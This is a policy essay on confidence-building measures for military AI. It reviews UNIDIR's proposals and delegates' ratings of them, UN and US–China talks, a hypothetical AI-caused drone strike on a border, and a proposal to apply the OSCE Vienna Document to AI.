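In December 2024, Persi Paoli and Dominioni suggested that states explore CBMs designed for AI. Their colleague Ioana Puscas, who researches AI in the same UNIDIR programme, had already published a list of such measures. She wrote all three publications of the institute's project on the subject. Her 2022 framing paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, explained the project's plan. *AI and International Security*, published in October 2023, classified the risks. In a longer study published in July 2024, also called *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, she proposed specific measures and reported what a group of states thought of them.

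Dominioni's known part in the project was small. In the 2023 report, Puscas thanks him and another colleague, Sarah Grand-Clement, for advice during the research. UNIDIR's road map on military AI, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), has six named authors, and he is not one of them. The institute submitted the road map to the UN under General Assembly resolution 79/239.

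### Two groups of risk

Puscas divides the risks into those of the technology itself and those it creates for global security. The first group includes safety failures, such as a system breaking down in conditions its training did not cover, and attacks that corrupt a system or steal its data. It also includes mistakes in how people work with the system, such as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily.

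The risks to global security are miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. For instance, a government might misjudge a rival because it relied on an AI forecasting tool, or someone might use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction.

A technical fault can quickly become a security problem. In the framing paper, Puscas gives the example of a drone that accidentally crosses into a neighbour's airspace when tensions are high. She also points out that a system can make a crisis worse without malfunctioning. Clashes short of war rarely grow into wars, because human commanders usually look for a way to avoid escalation. An AI system may trigger an automatic response or recommend something an experienced commander would not.

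CBMs can do most about miscalculation and unintended escalation between governments. They can do much less about a terrorist group that misuses AI.

### Ten proposals and their reception

The 2024 study contains ten proposals, which Puscas offered as a basis for discussion, not as UNIDIR's position. They cover AI in international security generally, so some are not specifically military. At a workshop in late May 2024, delegates from every UN regional group scored the proposals from 1 to 4 on political acceptability and on likely impact. The table gives the average scores for seven of the proposals.

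| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Hold military talks on situations that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Fund or train experts who review the legality of weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Agree on principles for high-risk uses of AI | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish an outline of how legal reviews work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
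| Create a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

In the military talks, officers from different countries would meet regularly, perhaps once a year, to discuss doctrine and rules of engagement. They would work through situations in which an autonomous system might cause escalation, explain how their forces would respond, and report back to their commands. If one side explains that its patrol drones turn for home when they lose their signal, the other may be less alarmed when a drone suddenly changes course. Puscas suggests that this option scored well on both counts because it commits states only to dialogue.

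Governments conduct legal reviews to check whether they can lawfully use a new weapon. States could publish the steps involved and the departments responsible while withholding sensitive details, or pay for training in countries that lack experts. Delegates preferred the training. Their preference resembles the OEWG talks, where states resisted measures they considered intrusive.

The option on high-risk uses involves more restraint. States would agree on politically but not legally binding joint declarations to keep AI out of particular settings or set strict limits on it. Delegates gave this option the highest impact score, but several others scored higher on acceptability.

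The scores are weak evidence for an exact ranking. Most are within a few tenths of a point of each other, and Puscas warns that they illustrate only the views of the states that took part. A delegate could also give a high score without committing a government to anything. The low score for a new expert group is more informative because it fits delegates' comments about the burden on small delegations and the risk of too many forums.

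None of the ten proposals is a network of military contact points, although Puscas mentions incident reporting as a possible starting point. In the more specific 2025 road map, Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that states notify each other of certain exercises or deployments involving AI, so that others do not misread them. They also propose joint groups of military technical experts and a way to report incidents and near misses.

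### Talks at the UN and between the United States and China

Persi Paoli and colleagues wanted a UN process on military AI as a whole to produce these measures, but no such process existed when they wrote. The General Assembly took a smaller step in December 2025, when it passed a resolution to hold three days of informal exchanges. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reports that Russia and the United States had opposed the resolution in committee. The vote in the full Assembly was 167 to 5, according to the United Nations.

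The exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. They reached no consensus, and Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, but most agreed that further consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador proposed that states use the following months to prepare options for the General Assembly's autumn session. UNODA was to give the Assembly's disarmament committee a factual summary.

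The exchanges could lead to a single, more permanent forum, according to *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), but the great powers are reluctant to develop norms together. Talks outside the UN have also struggled. Ermert (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of 80 states signed the recommendations of the third conference on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in Spain.

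The United States and China can act without waiting for a wider agreement. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The United States and the Soviet Union took bilateral measures of this kind during the Cold War, setting up a hotline in 1963 and concluding an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972. Puscas describes a proposal by the researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for a similar agreement on autonomous military systems, which would include rules of behaviour, information about deployments and consultations between armed forces.

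A channel between Washington and Beijing would help after a military accident only if it reached people who could explain what had happened and stop it from continuing.

### A misidentified target near a border

Suppose state A is flying armed drones along its border with state B during a tense week. An AI system analysing the drones' images mistakes a fuel lorry on B's side for a rocket launcher. The operator, who has less than a minute to decide, trusts the system and fires, killing two of B's soldiers. B's commander must now judge whether a wider attack has begun.

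Dominioni has not applied his findings to a case like this, so the comparison with the POC Directory is an inference and not his view.

The directory would probably connect the wrong people, because it lists diplomats and specialists in computer incidents, who do not command drones. B needs to reach an officer who can order A's other drones to hold fire, and that officer needs a counterpart who can delay B's response. A's armed forces may not know why the system failed, especially if they bought it abroad. In *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, Argüello (2026) warns that most states will depend on outside suppliers for advanced military AI, and that a supplier may control updates or have access to data. A might therefore need a foreign company's help to investigate.

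A could safely admit the strike at once, say that it was a mistake and announce that it is grounding the drones. It would be far less willing to share the images and technical records that explain the error, since B could use them to disguise a real launcher. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, expects states to hide the limitations of their military AI from adversaries. Sharing evidence is often easier after a cyberattack, as in the port example, because the victim is sharing the attacker's software.

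The two governments also have much less time, since an answer the next day would be useless to B's commander. But the first message does not have to explain the failure. If the two sides have already agreed on a communication line and wording, A can report a mistake and a ceasefire within minutes and investigate later. If B's own systems respond automatically, even minutes may be too long.

B can check part of A's answer by watching whether the drones leave and whether more strikes follow, but it cannot tell from outside whether the software really made the mistake. A government that had ordered the strike could blame its AI. Argüello recommends that states keep records that allow them to reconstruct incidents. These would help A's own investigators, but B would still be relying on files that A had kept and selected. The victim of a cyberattack is often better placed, because it can compare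 the other state's server records with its own.

Even an honest answer could cause suspicion. Experts at an internal UNIDIR workshop told Puscas that self-reporting is essential in cyberspace because outsiders can hardly monitor what states do there. But they also said that some governments do not submit reports under the Biological Weapons Convention, and others make mistakes in theirs because they are short of time or their agencies do not coordinate. If A first blamed the operator and later the software, B might conclude that A was lying.

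A border shooting caused by an AI mistake differs from an ordinary one because A may be running the same software on hundreds of drones, any of which could make the same mistake in similar conditions. B therefore needs to know whether A has stopped using the software along the whole border, not just whether it has grounded one drone.

The contact point used in cyber is therefore only partly suited to military AI. It can help A announce restraint that B can observe, if the armed forces run it and answer quickly. It is much less useful for establishing why the strike happened.

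### Small steps or the Vienna Document

Puscas suggests that states could develop CBMs for AI gradually, starting with a single-purpose measure such as incident reporting and adding other kinds of cooperation later. This approach lets governments take part before they agree on a definition of military AI or on whether they want a treaty. It also gives countries with little expertise time to acquire it. With Russia opposed to binding measures and the United States absent from the Geneva exchanges, a modest voluntary start may be the only one possible at the UN.

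The main objection is that states may take only the easy steps. B would learn almost nothing about the drones on its border from a national AI strategy, the option that delegates found most acceptable. Progress may also be as slow as it was on the POC Directory, while armed forces already use AI in combat. Klare notes that US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran in early 2026.

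Nicolò Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, would start from the Vienna Document, the OSCE's agreement on military transparency, whose rules armed forces already know. Its 1990 version provided for annual exchanges of military information and on-site inspections, and the 1999 version limited how often states could hold very large military activities. The current version, from 2011, does not cover military AI. Miotto thinks an update is unlikely soon because Russia's war against Ukraine has destroyed so much trust, so he proposes that states voluntarily apply parts of the existing document to AI.

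Under his proposal, states would include AI in the information they exchange on military budgets, research, planned equipment and doctrine. Senior officers would discuss it at an existing OSCE seminar. A state that deployed a new type of major weapon that uses AI would demonstrate it to the others. After an accident, states would use the document's procedure for hazardous military incidents, under which the state whose forces were involved should provide information and any affected state can ask for clarification. Each state already has a contact point for this.

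Miotto bases his case on a distinction between software and hardware. If a state stations an AI-guided drone at a border, he argues, its neighbours may care more about why it is there than about how well the software works. The state can explain the deployment, or show what the drone does, without sharing its code. He also draws on research into cyber CBMs, which found that even rivals are likely to exchange information on doctrine and how they organise their cyber forces, but unlikely to let each other observe cyber exercises.

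The proposal's weakness is that it leaves out the provisions that do most to let states check each other. Miotto considers inspections of AI software unrealistic and the observation of military activities too intrusive. His version is therefore as voluntary as Puscas's, though more detailed. Demonstrations would not replace inspections and observation, because a state could show its neighbours a drone and later change the software. A targeting system such as Maven could also run on computers far from any weapon that foreign officers might inspect. Miotto limits his study to AI in the kinds of equipment the Vienna Document covers, such as tanks and combat aircraft.

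The Vienna Document is still the better starting point for the drone strike. Its incident procedure is meant for military accidents, and A and B could use it without agreeing on what counts as AI. China does not belong to the OSCE, so the United States and China would have to write a similar procedure into their own incident channel.
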